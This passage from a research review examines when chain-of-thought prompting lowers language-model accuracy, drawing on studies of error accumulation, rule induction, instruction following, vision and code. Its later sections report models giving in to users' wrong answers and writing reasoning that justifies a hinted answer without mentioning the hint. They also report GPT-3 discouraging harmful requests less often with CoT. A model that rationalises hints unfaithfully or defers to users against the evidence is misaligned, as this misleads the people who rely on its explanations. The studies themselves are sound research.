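A later hand-labelled sample contained no calculation slips. In *Scheherazade*, Miner, Takashima and colleagues (2024) joined GSM8K problems into longer ones and classed all 40 of the wrong GPT-4o answers they read as misunderstandings. In one kind of error, something in the problem follows only "if it is true" that there are 17 ripe oranges, but the model treats the 17 as given and works backwards. Ordinary word problems rarely contain such conditions, so the joined problems may cause more misreadings than usual. Outside the sample, GPT-4o still sometimes repeated one incorrect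 calculation until it reached the output limit.

### How errors build up along a chain

Every additional step is another chance to go wrong. If each step is correct with probability r, the errors are independent, and any uncorrected error spoils the answer, then a chain of n steps is correct with probability rⁿ. When each step is 98% likely to be correct, a chain of ten steps has about an 82% chance of being correct, and a chain of fifty has about a 36% chance.

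Real chains can do better than this. Some mistakes are harmless. In one of LaMDA's chains printed by Wei and colleagues, two houses each have 4 windows outside the bedrooms. The model adds 4 and 4 and writes that each house has 8 such windows, but then correctly uses 8 as the total for both houses and gets the right answer. A model can also correct a slip in a later line. And the risk of misreading the question does not necessarily grow with the number of steps, since a model may misread it at the start of a short chain as easily as at the start of a long one.

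Accuracy can also fall faster with chain length than a constant error rate per step would predict. In another of Wei's tests, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, and every example in the prompt had two words. PaLM 540B got 94.8% right with three words, or about 98.2% per word if errors are independent. At that rate it should have got 93% right with four words, but it got 63%. The steps became less reliable as the chain grew longer than the examples.

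An early error can also grow as later steps use it. Zhang and colleagues show that the average error of a chain is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if all the earlier steps had been right. The second is how much its final answer changes because it followed its own steps instead of the correct ones. Suppose a model working out 7 × 26 writes 7 × 2 = 15, multiplies by 10 to get 150, adds 42 and answers 192. The final addition is correct, so the first part is zero. The whole error of 10 comes from the first step, which was off by 1 before the model multiplied by 10.

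How much error builds up over a long chain depends on whether each step shrinks or enlarges the error from earlier steps. Suppose each step adds a new error of 2 and multiplies the earlier error by a fixed factor. After ten steps, the total is about 4 if the factor is 0.5, 20 if it is 1, and 227 if it is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the second part follows the same three patterns, staying bounded, growing linearly, or growing exponentially. Their proof requires that a small change in one step causes only a limited change in the next. Without that condition, there is no upper limit, and a model that is almost right on every single question can still end up far from the correct answer.

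A condition in a problem's text can give a small change a large effect. In one problem that Miner and colleagues constructed, James runs 3 sprints three times a week if Janet makes 16 dollars a day, and 2 sprints otherwise. Janet's correct total is 18 dollars, so a model that miscalculates it as 16 will use 3 sprints instead of 2. Their forward chains present the problems in the order the model must solve them, while in their backward chains each problem depends on a later one. GPT-4o solved 97.1% of single problems, so if errors were independent, its expected accuracy on a chain of n problems would be 0.971ⁿ.

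| Problems in the chain | Expected if errors are independent | GPT-4o, forward | GPT-4o, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 78.5% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |

Accuracy on forward chains falls well below the expected figure by the tenth problem. It falls much further on backward chains, which contain the same number of problems, so the number of steps cannot be the main cause. In a backward chain, the model has to understand the text to work out which problem to solve first.

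Two other models' scores are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 28.0% of the two-problem forward chains but 87.9% of the backward ones, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 26.8% of the forward chains and 47.7% of the backward ones. Accumulated slips cannot explain such a steep drop after one extra problem. The scoring method might explain it, because the script checks for every intermediate answer and can mark a correct solution wrong if the model skips one. Miner and colleagues checked samples of errors by hand only for GPT-4o and o1-preview. o1-preview, a reasoning model, still solved 92.5% of the backward chains with ten problems.

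## Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, CoT lowers accuracy by more than the disputed 5.7-point loss in the MedGemma experiment. Most of these tasks don't involve a series of intermediate results worth storing, which is what makes CoT useful in arithmetic. They require the model to recognise something, pick up a pattern from examples, or follow a list of requirements while it writes.

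### Six tasks from psychology

People do worse at certain tasks when they have to put their thinking into words. In a classic experiment, people who described a face were then worse at recognising it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, built much larger versions of six such tasks from psychology and tested models on them with and without CoT. CoT clearly lowered accuracy on three of the six.

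Written reasoning lowers accuracy on artificial grammar learning. Each grammar is a small network of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and every route through the network spells a "word". The model gets 15 words from one grammar and must classify a new string as belonging to that grammar or not. Half of the new strings belong, and the rest are valid words with one letter replaced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test used 4,400 strings across 100 grammars.

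In the face task, the model sees a face and must then pick the same person out of five candidates. All five fit the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so that description cannot identify the right one. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, CoT | Faces, direct | Faces, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
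| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | not tested | not tested |

With CoT, GPT-4o lost more than half of its margin over guessing on the grammar task. Three other Llama models lost about 2 points each, but their direct scores, between 54% and 61%, were already close to guessing. Two InternVL2 models also did worse on the face task with CoT. Both scored below chance even without it, because weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

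CoT prompting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23.1 points, as the table shows. The 36.3-point drop reported in the paper's abstract is between two different models, so it does not measure the effect of prompting. On 440 of the grammar strings, GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%, while o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

The third harmful case is classification with exceptions. The model goes through a list of ten vehicles, assigns each to one of two categories and is told the right answer after each guess. It repeats the list until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. One feature predicts the category for 80% of the vehicles, three are irrelevant, and each vehicle has a unique licence plate. Earlier guesses and corrections stay in the prompt, so from the second pass on, the model only has to find the matching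 plate and copy the answer.

GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when answering directly and 12.5 with CoT. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o's accuracy with CoT stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, which is the score from following the 80% feature and ignoring the exceptions. Errors persisted with CoT, whereas they went away after a pass or two with direct answering. By default the model reasoned towards a simple rule, but when a prompt explicitly told it to match licence plates, CoT did as well as direct answering.

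The other three tasks did not show the same harm, and Liu and colleagues have a reason for each.

- **Spotting a contradiction.** People who try to explain how two statements could both be true become worse at noticing that they conflict. The human participants had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it. With CoT, GPT-4o went from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best at answering directly, lost 4 to 5 points on the same set.
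- **Tilting cups.** People judge better at what angle water will reach a cup's rim if they imagine the movement instead of talking it through. Models have no experience of movement to draw on, and CoT made no significant difference to any of the five tested. With only 100 problems, though, the test could easily have missed a loss of a few points.
- **Choosing a flat.** People choose badly when they deliberate over dozens of facts that they saw briefly. A model keeps all the facts in its prompt and can add them up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when the best flat was clearly better than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B collapsed, from 43% to 20% in the same condition, because it often deliberated without ever giving an answer.

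These explanations came after the results for some models were known, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may instead have removed whatever makes the tasks hard for people. Human failures are still a good guide to finding tasks where CoT lowers accuracy. The average loss across all six tasks was larger than in any of 100,000 random samples of CoT comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' data.

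### Working out a rule from examples

Grammar learning is one of many tasks in which the model has to infer a rule. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models without reasoning training on nine datasets of such tasks. Some datasets show pairs of grids and ask for the same transformation of a new grid. Others pair lists of numbers, or English sentences with their translations into an artificial language. Direct answers beat CoT by an average of 5.1 points, a relative advantage of 20.4%, which implies average scores of about 30% for direct answers and 25% for CoT. The gap was wider on grids than on text, and it grew with the number of examples in the prompt.

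This is compatible with the large gains from CoT on other symbolic tasks. A model that has to join the last letters of several words is given the rule and only has to apply it, whereas in Zheng's datasets it has to work out the rule.

Two experiments with six of the models tested whether the reasoning lowers accuracy merely by separating the examples from the answer. In the first, the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, so distance alone accounts for some of the loss. But on two datasets the models did better after the filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something in the content of the reasoning must also lower accuracy. In the second experiment, the researchers placed finished chains of thought before the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the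 answer. Accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

The written reasoning often states a wrong rule. On two datasets with known rules, the models were better at applying the correct rule when they had it than at finding it. On MiniSCAN, one of the artificial languages, they did both in only 5.3% of cases, yet CoT got 16.7% of the answers right, so most of the correct answers did not come from a correct stated rule. Zheng and colleagues think the model also matches patterns implicitly, as it does when answering directly, and that this often produces a correct answer despite bad reasoning. In support, they found that among questions CoT got right, a wrong stated rule with a correct direct answer was 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN as a correct stated rule with a wrong direct answer, and 7.5 times as common on the number lists. This is suggestive, but a correct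 direct answer in one run does not show how the model reached its answer in another.

*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out the hidden rules of games from short records of chess, poker, dice or blackjack. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a poker rule that five prime-numbered cards beat three of a kind. On one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

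This experiment compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models, rather than one model with and without CoT prompting. It also pairs a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is many times larger, so size could account for some of the gap.

The study's more useful contribution is its account of where a chain can fail. At each step the model picks a sub-question, answers it and moves its current belief some way towards the result. If e is the distance between the belief and the truth, then

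eₖ = (1 − γα) × eₖ₋₁ − γε

Here γ is how far the model moves at each step, α is how relevant the sub-question is, and ε is the error in answering it. Suppose the distance is 10 and γ is 0.5. A perfectly relevant sub-question (α = 1) cuts the distance to 5 if the model answers it without error. An irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it at 10, and a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it to 12.5. Jin and colleagues call a badly chosen sub-question a decomposition failure and a wrong answer to a good one a solving failure. The third kind, a summarising failure, happens when the model stops too early or too late.

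They also present a theorem that error first falls and then rises as a chain gets longer. If γ and the average α stay constant, the sum of the two main parts of their error formula moves towards a fixed level without reversing. The later rise must therefore come from a third part, the extra variance from sub-questions of uneven quality, growing fast enough.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of three reasoning models by hand in an earlier version of the study, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. Solving failures made up between 79% and 95% of the errors, depending on the game and model. The largest group of solving failures was arithmetic used where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers, which accounted for 40% to 61% of all errors. These figures are shares of the failures, although the paper calls them error rates. Combining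 templates for breaking down the task, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens made the reasoning models more accurate than the non-reasoning ones in most games. As with the licence plates, a better method of reasoning removed much of the harm.

### Following instructions

A prompt may ask for a summary in lower case, under 100 words and without commas. These requirements are easy to check, but a model can easily forget one. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how many such requirements models met with and without CoT, judging only the final answer. Their simpler benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with one to three requirements each.

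CoT lowered the IFEval scores of 10 of the 11 non-reasoning models, and the average over all 11 fell from 71.1% to 65.3%. Llama 3 8B fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point. Mixtral was the only model to improve, gaining 3.4 points. On ComplexBench, whose requirements depend on each other, every model did worse with CoT, though DeepSeek-V3 again lost very little.

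Li and colleagues read through the outputs to see which requirements had changed hands:

| CoT tends to help with | CoT tends to hurt |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON, markdown or quotation marks around the output | Word limits and lower-case-only text |
| Unusual wording, such as using the letter q six times | Repeating the prompt exactly, or ending on a set phrase |
| Leaving out the final punctuation mark | Bans on commas, on English or on commentary |

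In the cases on the right, the model planned the content but failed to follow a mechanical rule, or broke one by adding something meant to help, such as a translation or an explanation. The division is not clean, since using exactly 15 capitalised words is among the successes and exceeding a limit on capitalised words is among the failures. The paper gives no counts for these patterns, so they show which kinds of error CoT fixes and adds, but not how often.

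A trained classifier recovered much of the lost accuracy by deciding which prompts needed reasoning. With the classifier, Llama 3 8B scored 69.7% on IFEval, still below the 75.2% it scored without reasoning.

### Images

For vision-language models, the effect of CoT depends on whether the difficulty lies in perception or reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with CoT in 14 non-reasoning models. CoT lowered average scores by 4.6 points on visual grounding (finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to), 3.3 on questions that combine an image with outside knowledge, and 4.8 on counting objects. It raised them by 6.1 points on mathematics, 2.9 on science and 4.9 on questions about several images. For questions about several images, the models tended to describe each image and then reason about the descriptions, which works if the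 descriptions contain the information needed to answer.

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates kinds of visual error more finely, using photographs edited to trigger particular mistakes. In one, a squirrel has spiky quills, and a model that relies on what squirrels usually look like will report soft grey fur. The averages below cover the 11 models tested both with and without written reasoning.

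| Task | Typical mistake | Average change with CoT | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered features | Reporting what is normal for the object | +4.3 points | 9 of 11 |
| Erased objects | Reporting something that usually appears alongside | −0.5 points | 5 of 11 |
| Spotting a change between two images | Missing a small edit | −5.6 points | 2 of 11 |
| Counting many objects | Getting the number wrong | −7.1 points | 0 of 11 |

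CoT reduced one kind of false statement about images and increased others. With CoT, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 8.0 points higher on altered features, but 8.6 points lower on counting and 10.0 points lower on spotting changes. Its overall score fell by 4.1 points.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model label the errors that remained with CoT. In almost half of the counting errors, the tested model relied on a regular pattern and missed objects outside it. In another 31%, it counted one by one and lost its place. The labels cover only the CoT outputs, so they cannot show which mistakes did not occur without CoT.

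### Code

*Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models on 350 quantum programming exercises, using seven prompts. Average scores were similar, at 55.4% with a plain prompt, 56.3% with CoT and 57.8% with five solved examples. CoT was the best of the seven prompts for only three models, two of which had reasoning training.

The kinds of error differed more. CoT produced 245 NameErrors, which occur when code uses a name it never defined, and 98 SyntaxErrors, while the five-example prompt produced 61 of each. Cruz-Benito and Faro suspect that a model introduces a variable in its written reasoning and then uses it in the program without defining it there.

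Each prompt covered 5,600 runs, so the accuracy figures imply about 84 more failures with CoT than with five examples. NameErrors and SyntaxErrors together rose by 221, so CoT must have had roughly 140 fewer failures of other kinds, such as programs that run but give the wrong result. Some of that reduction may not be real, because a program that stops at an undefined name could also contain logical mistakes that went undetected.

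The fourfold rise in NameErrors from the five-example prompt to CoT is also weaker evidence about CoT than it seems. Solved examples show the model what a complete program looks like, which probably prevents such errors. The seven prompts produced 1,152 NameErrors in total, and the five prompts other than CoT and the five-example prompt averaged 169 each. If the one-example and three-example prompts did as well as the five-example one, the three prompts without examples averaged about 241, practically the same as CoT. The counts also combine reasoning and non-reasoning models. They are consistent with variables getting lost between reasoning and code, but comparing CoT with the plain prompt would test that idea much better.

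### Three explanations

One explanation is a verbal bottleneck. Faces and the statistics of an artificial grammar are hard to put into words, so an answer that relies on a written description loses information. This explanation fits the face task well, and perhaps counting. It fits badly where the relevant information is easy to put into words, such as a licence plate or, in the instruction-following tasks, the rule "no commas". The model can also still use the image or the examples while it writes the answer, so the bottleneck can only lower accuracy if the model relies too heavily on its own text.

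Another explanation is that the reasoning draws attention away from the input. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Li and colleagues found that models pay less attention to the requirements in a prompt when they write their answer after CoT. *Look Light, Think Heavy* reports a similar shift of attention away from the image, though in reasoning models. These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because attention weights add up to 1, so several hundred extra tokens will tend to reduce the share of everything else even if they do no harm. The experiment with recited sonnets is better evidence because the researchers changed the distance and accuracy fell.

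The remaining explanation is that the model starts with the right answer and the reasoning overwrites it. GPT-3 did this visibly when it moved the toy car from the child's room to the house. In 13.2% of the errors on altered features in ReactBench, the model first noted the strange feature and then explained it away. This shows that overwriting happens, but in most of the errors on that task the model never reported the feature correctly. If a model answers a question correctly without CoT and incorrectly with it, that doesn't prove the reasoning overwrote a correct answer, because the model may never have reached one in the run with reasoning.

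### What the hidden states contain

In late 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for correct answers in models' hidden states that the written reasoning fails to give. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token. They saved hidden states from the chains of thought that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote on 25 tasks. They then ran each question again with a prompt for a direct answer and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with a saved one, a technique known as patching. They labelled the saved state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

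CoT raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama and from 52% to 77% for Qwen, but it lowered both models' accuracy on two tasks. When the models recommended a film similar to four others, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 60% for Qwen. When they picked a humorous edit of a name, it fell from 71% to 62% for Llama and from 54% to 51% for Qwen.

For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, with about 19 tokens of output instead of 197 and 245. On the tasks where CoT had lowered accuracy, accuracy was 22 to 36 points higher than with direct answers. The method also corrected 64% (Llama) and 70% (Qwen) of the questions that both prompts had got wrong.

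These scores do not show how well the models could do on new questions, because the researchers made each direction from states in that question's own chain, which they had selected by checking the patched answers against the answer key. On a question with two options, any state that pushes the model off its wrong answer counts as recovering, even if it contains nothing like a solution. A direction made from states known to produce the right answer will often produce it again. Directions made from the failed states alone cut accuracy to 9% and 16%.

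Luck in the selection does not explain all of the recoveries, however. Given one recovering state and one failed state from questions it had not seen, a simple classifier would rank them correctly about 84% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Arithmetic answers are also hard to get right by chance. On arithmetic problems, the patched models still wrote out short calculations, which agrees with the earlier evidence that arithmetic needs written steps.

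The result counts against a strict verbal bottleneck, because states computed during a failed chain can still lead to the right answer when the chain's text does not. It is compatible with both of the other explanations. Mehrafarin and Konstas favour overwriting for the film and name tasks, which need no intermediate steps, and suggest that the chain moves the model away from its original answer. Their method cannot confirm this, because its directions average states from anywhere in the chain. A sharper test would check whether the states that lead to the right answer are more common near the start of a failed chain than near its end.

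The experiment also didn't produce a way to recover the lost accuracy. Accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answers when Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, and when they trained a model to predict each direction from the direct prompt. Asking for a direct answer is still the better choice when using either model to recommend films.

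## Reasoning that argues for a biased or suggested answer

A model can start out favouring a wrong answer and then produce reasoning that supports it. This differs from overwriting, where the model starts with a right answer and moves away from it. The initial preference may come from training, as with a stereotype, or from the prompt, as when a user mentions which option they think is right.

### Two stages

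Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare this to the human habit of seeking and interpreting evidence so that it supports an existing belief. They split CoT into two stages, writing the reasoning and then answering from it:

P(reasoning, answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

A leaning could distort either factor. The model might write one-sided reasoning, or it might answer against what the reasoning supports.

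Wan and colleagues estimated a model's leaning from the probability it gives each option when it answers directly. They measured the leaning's strength by the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, divided by log n, where n is the number of options. The result is 1 if all options are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. With five options, probabilities of 0.96 for one and 0.01 for each of the others give about 0.14, a strong leaning.

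The most detailed results come from Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. When Mistral leaned strongly toward an answer before reasoning, it wrote shorter reasoning, devoted less of it to rejecting the other options, and more often supported the answer it would have given directly. Wan and colleagues determined which option a chain supported by having four other models read it and vote. Mistral's accuracy with CoT fell steadily as its initial leaning went from confidently right to confidently wrong, but the rate at which its final answers matched its reasoning changed much less. Most of the extra errors therefore arose while it was writing the reasoning.

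To test the answering stage, the researchers gave one model reasoning written by another that supported an option the first model did not favour. A model with a strong leaning followed the reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the models and the dataset, compared with 57% to 83% for a model with a weak leaning. The borrowed reasoning may be wrong, so rejecting it is not always a mistake, but a strong leaning can outweigh an argument in the prompt.

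| Change in accuracy with CoT (points) | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −2.1 | +3.7 | +14.3 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | +0.2 | +6.7 | +10.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | −0.8 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | +3.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | +7.4 | +5.7 | +2.6 |
| AQuA (algebra) | +12.6 | +18.9 | +28.4 |

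Wan and colleagues expected performance to suffer most on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, because they call for subjective judgement and unstated knowledge. This roughly fits the results for Mistral, but not those for OLMo, which gained more on CommonsenseQA than on any other dataset outside algebra. They attribute the difference to Mistral's much stronger leanings on nearly every dataset, which leave less room for reasoning to change its answers. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

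A model that lacks a fact will favour the wrong option and write bad reasoning, even if neither causes the other. To show that a bias towards an answer distorts the reasoning, researchers therefore have to introduce the bias themselves.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used prompts that favoured a particular answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer but said they were curious what the model thought. The models shifted towards the hinted option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, hinting at a wrong option lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language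 Models* (2026).

That figure measures the effect of adding a hint, not the effect of adding CoT. Turpin's team found that in some settings CoT led models to a hinted answer that they would not have given when answering directly.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine kinds of bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo. For most of these biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when something in the prompt pointed to it. Results for six of the biases, all with CoT, are below.

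| What the prompt contained | Increase in choosing the wrong option |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact about the option's first letter | 14 points |
| The user's suggestion that the option is right | 23 points |
| The option inserted as the model's own earlier answer | 33 points |
| The same question as a worked example, with the wrong answer | 36 points |
| A black square beside the option, after examples with a square beside each right answer | 52 points |
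| An argument for the option | 67 points |

Inserting an answer is the most direct test of the two-stage account, because it commits the model to an answer it didn't choose. GPT-3.5 tended to defend the inserted answer even though the prompt told it not to let that answer influence it. Including an argument also had a large effect, which shows that written reasoning can strongly steer an answer, no matter who wrote the reasoning.

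Chua and colleagues chose test questions on which GPT-3.5 showed strong effects, so the typical effect is probably smaller. They also read 1,040 biased answers from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it. The original model's answers mentioned the user's suggestion and the supplied argument in 4% of the relevant cases each, and never mentioned the other influences.

Some of the biased reasoning is hard to spot. For example, investment tax credits are the right answer to a question about what is likely to produce stronger economic growth. A biased prompt led GPT-3.5 to choose a falling stock of capital goods instead, on the grounds that businesses might be replacing old equipment with more efficient technology. Chua and colleagues judged 27% of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU under biased prompts to be biased but coherent, like this one, and another 24% biased and incoherent.

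Readers often miss what an explanation leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people explanations of moral judgements, some with deliberate flaws. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 39% of those with a missing step, compared with 16% of sound ones. An unmentioned hint is a different kind of omission, but it should be harder to notice because the reader may not know the hint existed.

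### Stereotypes and harmful questions

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tested biases that models learn in training. Their stereotype questions give too little information to answer, so the right option is always some form of "unknown". One question asks which of two sentences about an American soldier recovering in hospital is more accurate, one naming him Mike and the other Chen Lang. GPT-3 chose "unknown" when it answered directly. With zero-shot CoT, it wrote that it could find no information about Chen Lang's nationality, although the sentence states that he is American, and chose Mike.

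The team also asked 200 questions that request help with something harmful, and counted how often the model discouraged the behaviour. CoT lowered the rate of unbiased answers by 8.8 points on average and the rate of discouraging responses by 19.4. These averages hide very different results for the three versions of GPT-3:

| Model | Stereotype tests, change with CoT | Harmful questions, change with CoT |
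|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | −11 points | −1 point |
| text-davinci-002 | −18 points | −4 points |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 points | −53 points |

Almost all of the average loss on harmful questions comes from text-davinci-003, which discouraged the harmful behaviour in 78% of cases without CoT and in 25% with it. The two older models discouraged it in only 19% of cases without CoT, so their rates had little room to fall. Better training had mostly removed the harm from CoT on stereotype tests by text-davinci-003, but not on harmful questions.

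Shaikh and colleagues read 150 outputs in which CoT had turned an acceptable answer from text-davinci-002 into a biased or harmful one. On the stereotype tests, 45% of the chains openly used a characteristic such as gender to choose between the options. The rest stated some facts and then jumped to a conclusion. In 37%, the model invented stereotyped details that resolved the ambiguity.

A later test suggests that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-3, though it used reasoning models. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were more accurate on BBQ, one of the stereotype tests that Shaikh's team used, but in many cases amplified stereotypes, particularly when the question was ambiguous. Stereotypes also appeared more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers. We can't infer from these results, or from the size of the GPT-3 effects,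 what a CoT prompt does to a current non-reasoning model.

### Other cognitive biases

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge which of two answers to a question was better, with and without giving reasons first. Each score below is the percentage of pairs on which the bias determined the choice, except the score for length preference, which is the excess over an even split.

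| Bias | GPT-3.5, without → with reasons | GPT-4, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whichever answer "most people" prefer | 52.4 → 36.8 | 21.4 → 16.5 |
| Choosing whichever answer carries the label "You" | 7.6 → 9.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |
| Preferring the longer answer | 9.6 → 10.8 | 3.1 → 3.8 |
| Always choosing the answer listed first | 20.0 → 21.1 | 6.2 → 5.9 |
| Always choosing the answer listed second | 4.2 → 4.0 | 9.0 → 8.3 |
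| Choosing whichever answer has an irrelevant remark attached | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 1.0 |

Asking for reasons clearly reduced only the tendency to follow the majority. Both models became slightly more likely to favour their own answers and longer answers, and order effects barely changed. A sixth bias, a change in judgement when the prompt revealed which models had written the answers, became stronger in GPT-3.5. Warning the models about the majority effect reduced it more than asking for reasons did, to 26.0% in GPT-3.5 and 14.2% in GPT-4.

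### When written steps reduce deference

CoT can also weaken social pressures other than the majority effect. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models about 3,000 questions with right answers and about 3,000 opinion questions. Each prompt contained a hint, either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". They then compared direct answers with CoT question by question. In the table, the number before the slash is how many questions the model followed the hint on only when answering directly, and the number after it is how many it followed the hint on only with CoT.

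| Model | Right answer exists, user's hint | Right answer exists, professor's hint | Opinion, user's hint | Opinion, professor's hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 332 / 26 | 638 / 11 | 624 / 86 | 1,161 / 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 / 69 | 232 / 35 | 315 / 278 | 932 / 103 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 147 / 89 | 251 / 63 | 71 / 194 | 530 / 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 170 / 88 | 290 / 29 | 225 / 598 | 922 / 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 / 159 | 64 / 194 | 7 / 615 | 329 / 370 |

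On questions with a right answer, CoT reduced deference in four of the five models, often by a lot. It increased Claude's deference in every column, which contradicts the paper's statement that CoT reduces deference across all settings. On opinion questions with a user's hint, CoT also increased deference in Gemma and GPT-3.5.

CoT itself, rather than deference to the hint, may account for part of that increase. Feng and colleagues chose each hint to differ from the model's answer to a neutral prompt, and they describe the direct answer to that prompt as their baseline. Many of the opinion questions have only two options. If CoT alone changes the model's answer to one of these, the new answer matches the hint and appears in the table as deference. Chua's team avoided this problem by subtracting how often the model chose the same option with CoT and no hint.

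Similar caution applies to the reductions, because Llama switched to an option that was neither its original answer nor the hint in 31% to 37% of cases with CoT, compared with 4% to 5% without it. CoT may therefore have replaced some of its deference with other mistakes. The hints on questions with a right answer were also always wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a model can score better on such tests simply by rejecting suggestions more often, and adds questions on which the user is right and the model is wrong. Running both kinds of question with and without CoT would show whether reasoning helps a model distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

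Feng and colleagues also estimated which answer three of the models favoured internally at ten points along each chain. The models shifted from their original answer towards the hinted one when CoT led to deference, and from the hinted answer towards their original one when CoT prevented it. The way the researchers sorted the chains explains where the models ended but not where they started, and the starting points show that a model's initial leaning does not determine its final answer.

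### What separates the cases

CoT should help most when the model can work out the answer from the text. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning off. The model answered a logic puzzle, and the user then pushed a wrong answer three times. The models ended up adopting that answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On easy puzzles, models that rejected the user's answer often quoted the clue that ruled it out.

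On the harder puzzles, models gave in far more often when they could not reliably solve the puzzle (35.5%) than when they could (3.5%). On personal choices, which have no answer to check, they endorsed the user's preference in 77.0% of conversations.

Yang and colleagues reran two of the models in reasoning mode at maximum effort, though they did not compare CoT with direct answers. Reasoning reliably protected the models only on the puzzles, where answers could be verified. Neither model gave in on any puzzle. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44% to 25%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

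The stereotype tests fit this pattern. Their text supports no answer except "unknown", so a model that keeps reasoning towards a definite choice has to rely on something outside the text. Supplying missing facts should have the opposite effect. When the prompt included them, the gain from CoT on StrategyQA roughly doubled for Mistral and Llama but shrank slightly for OLMo.

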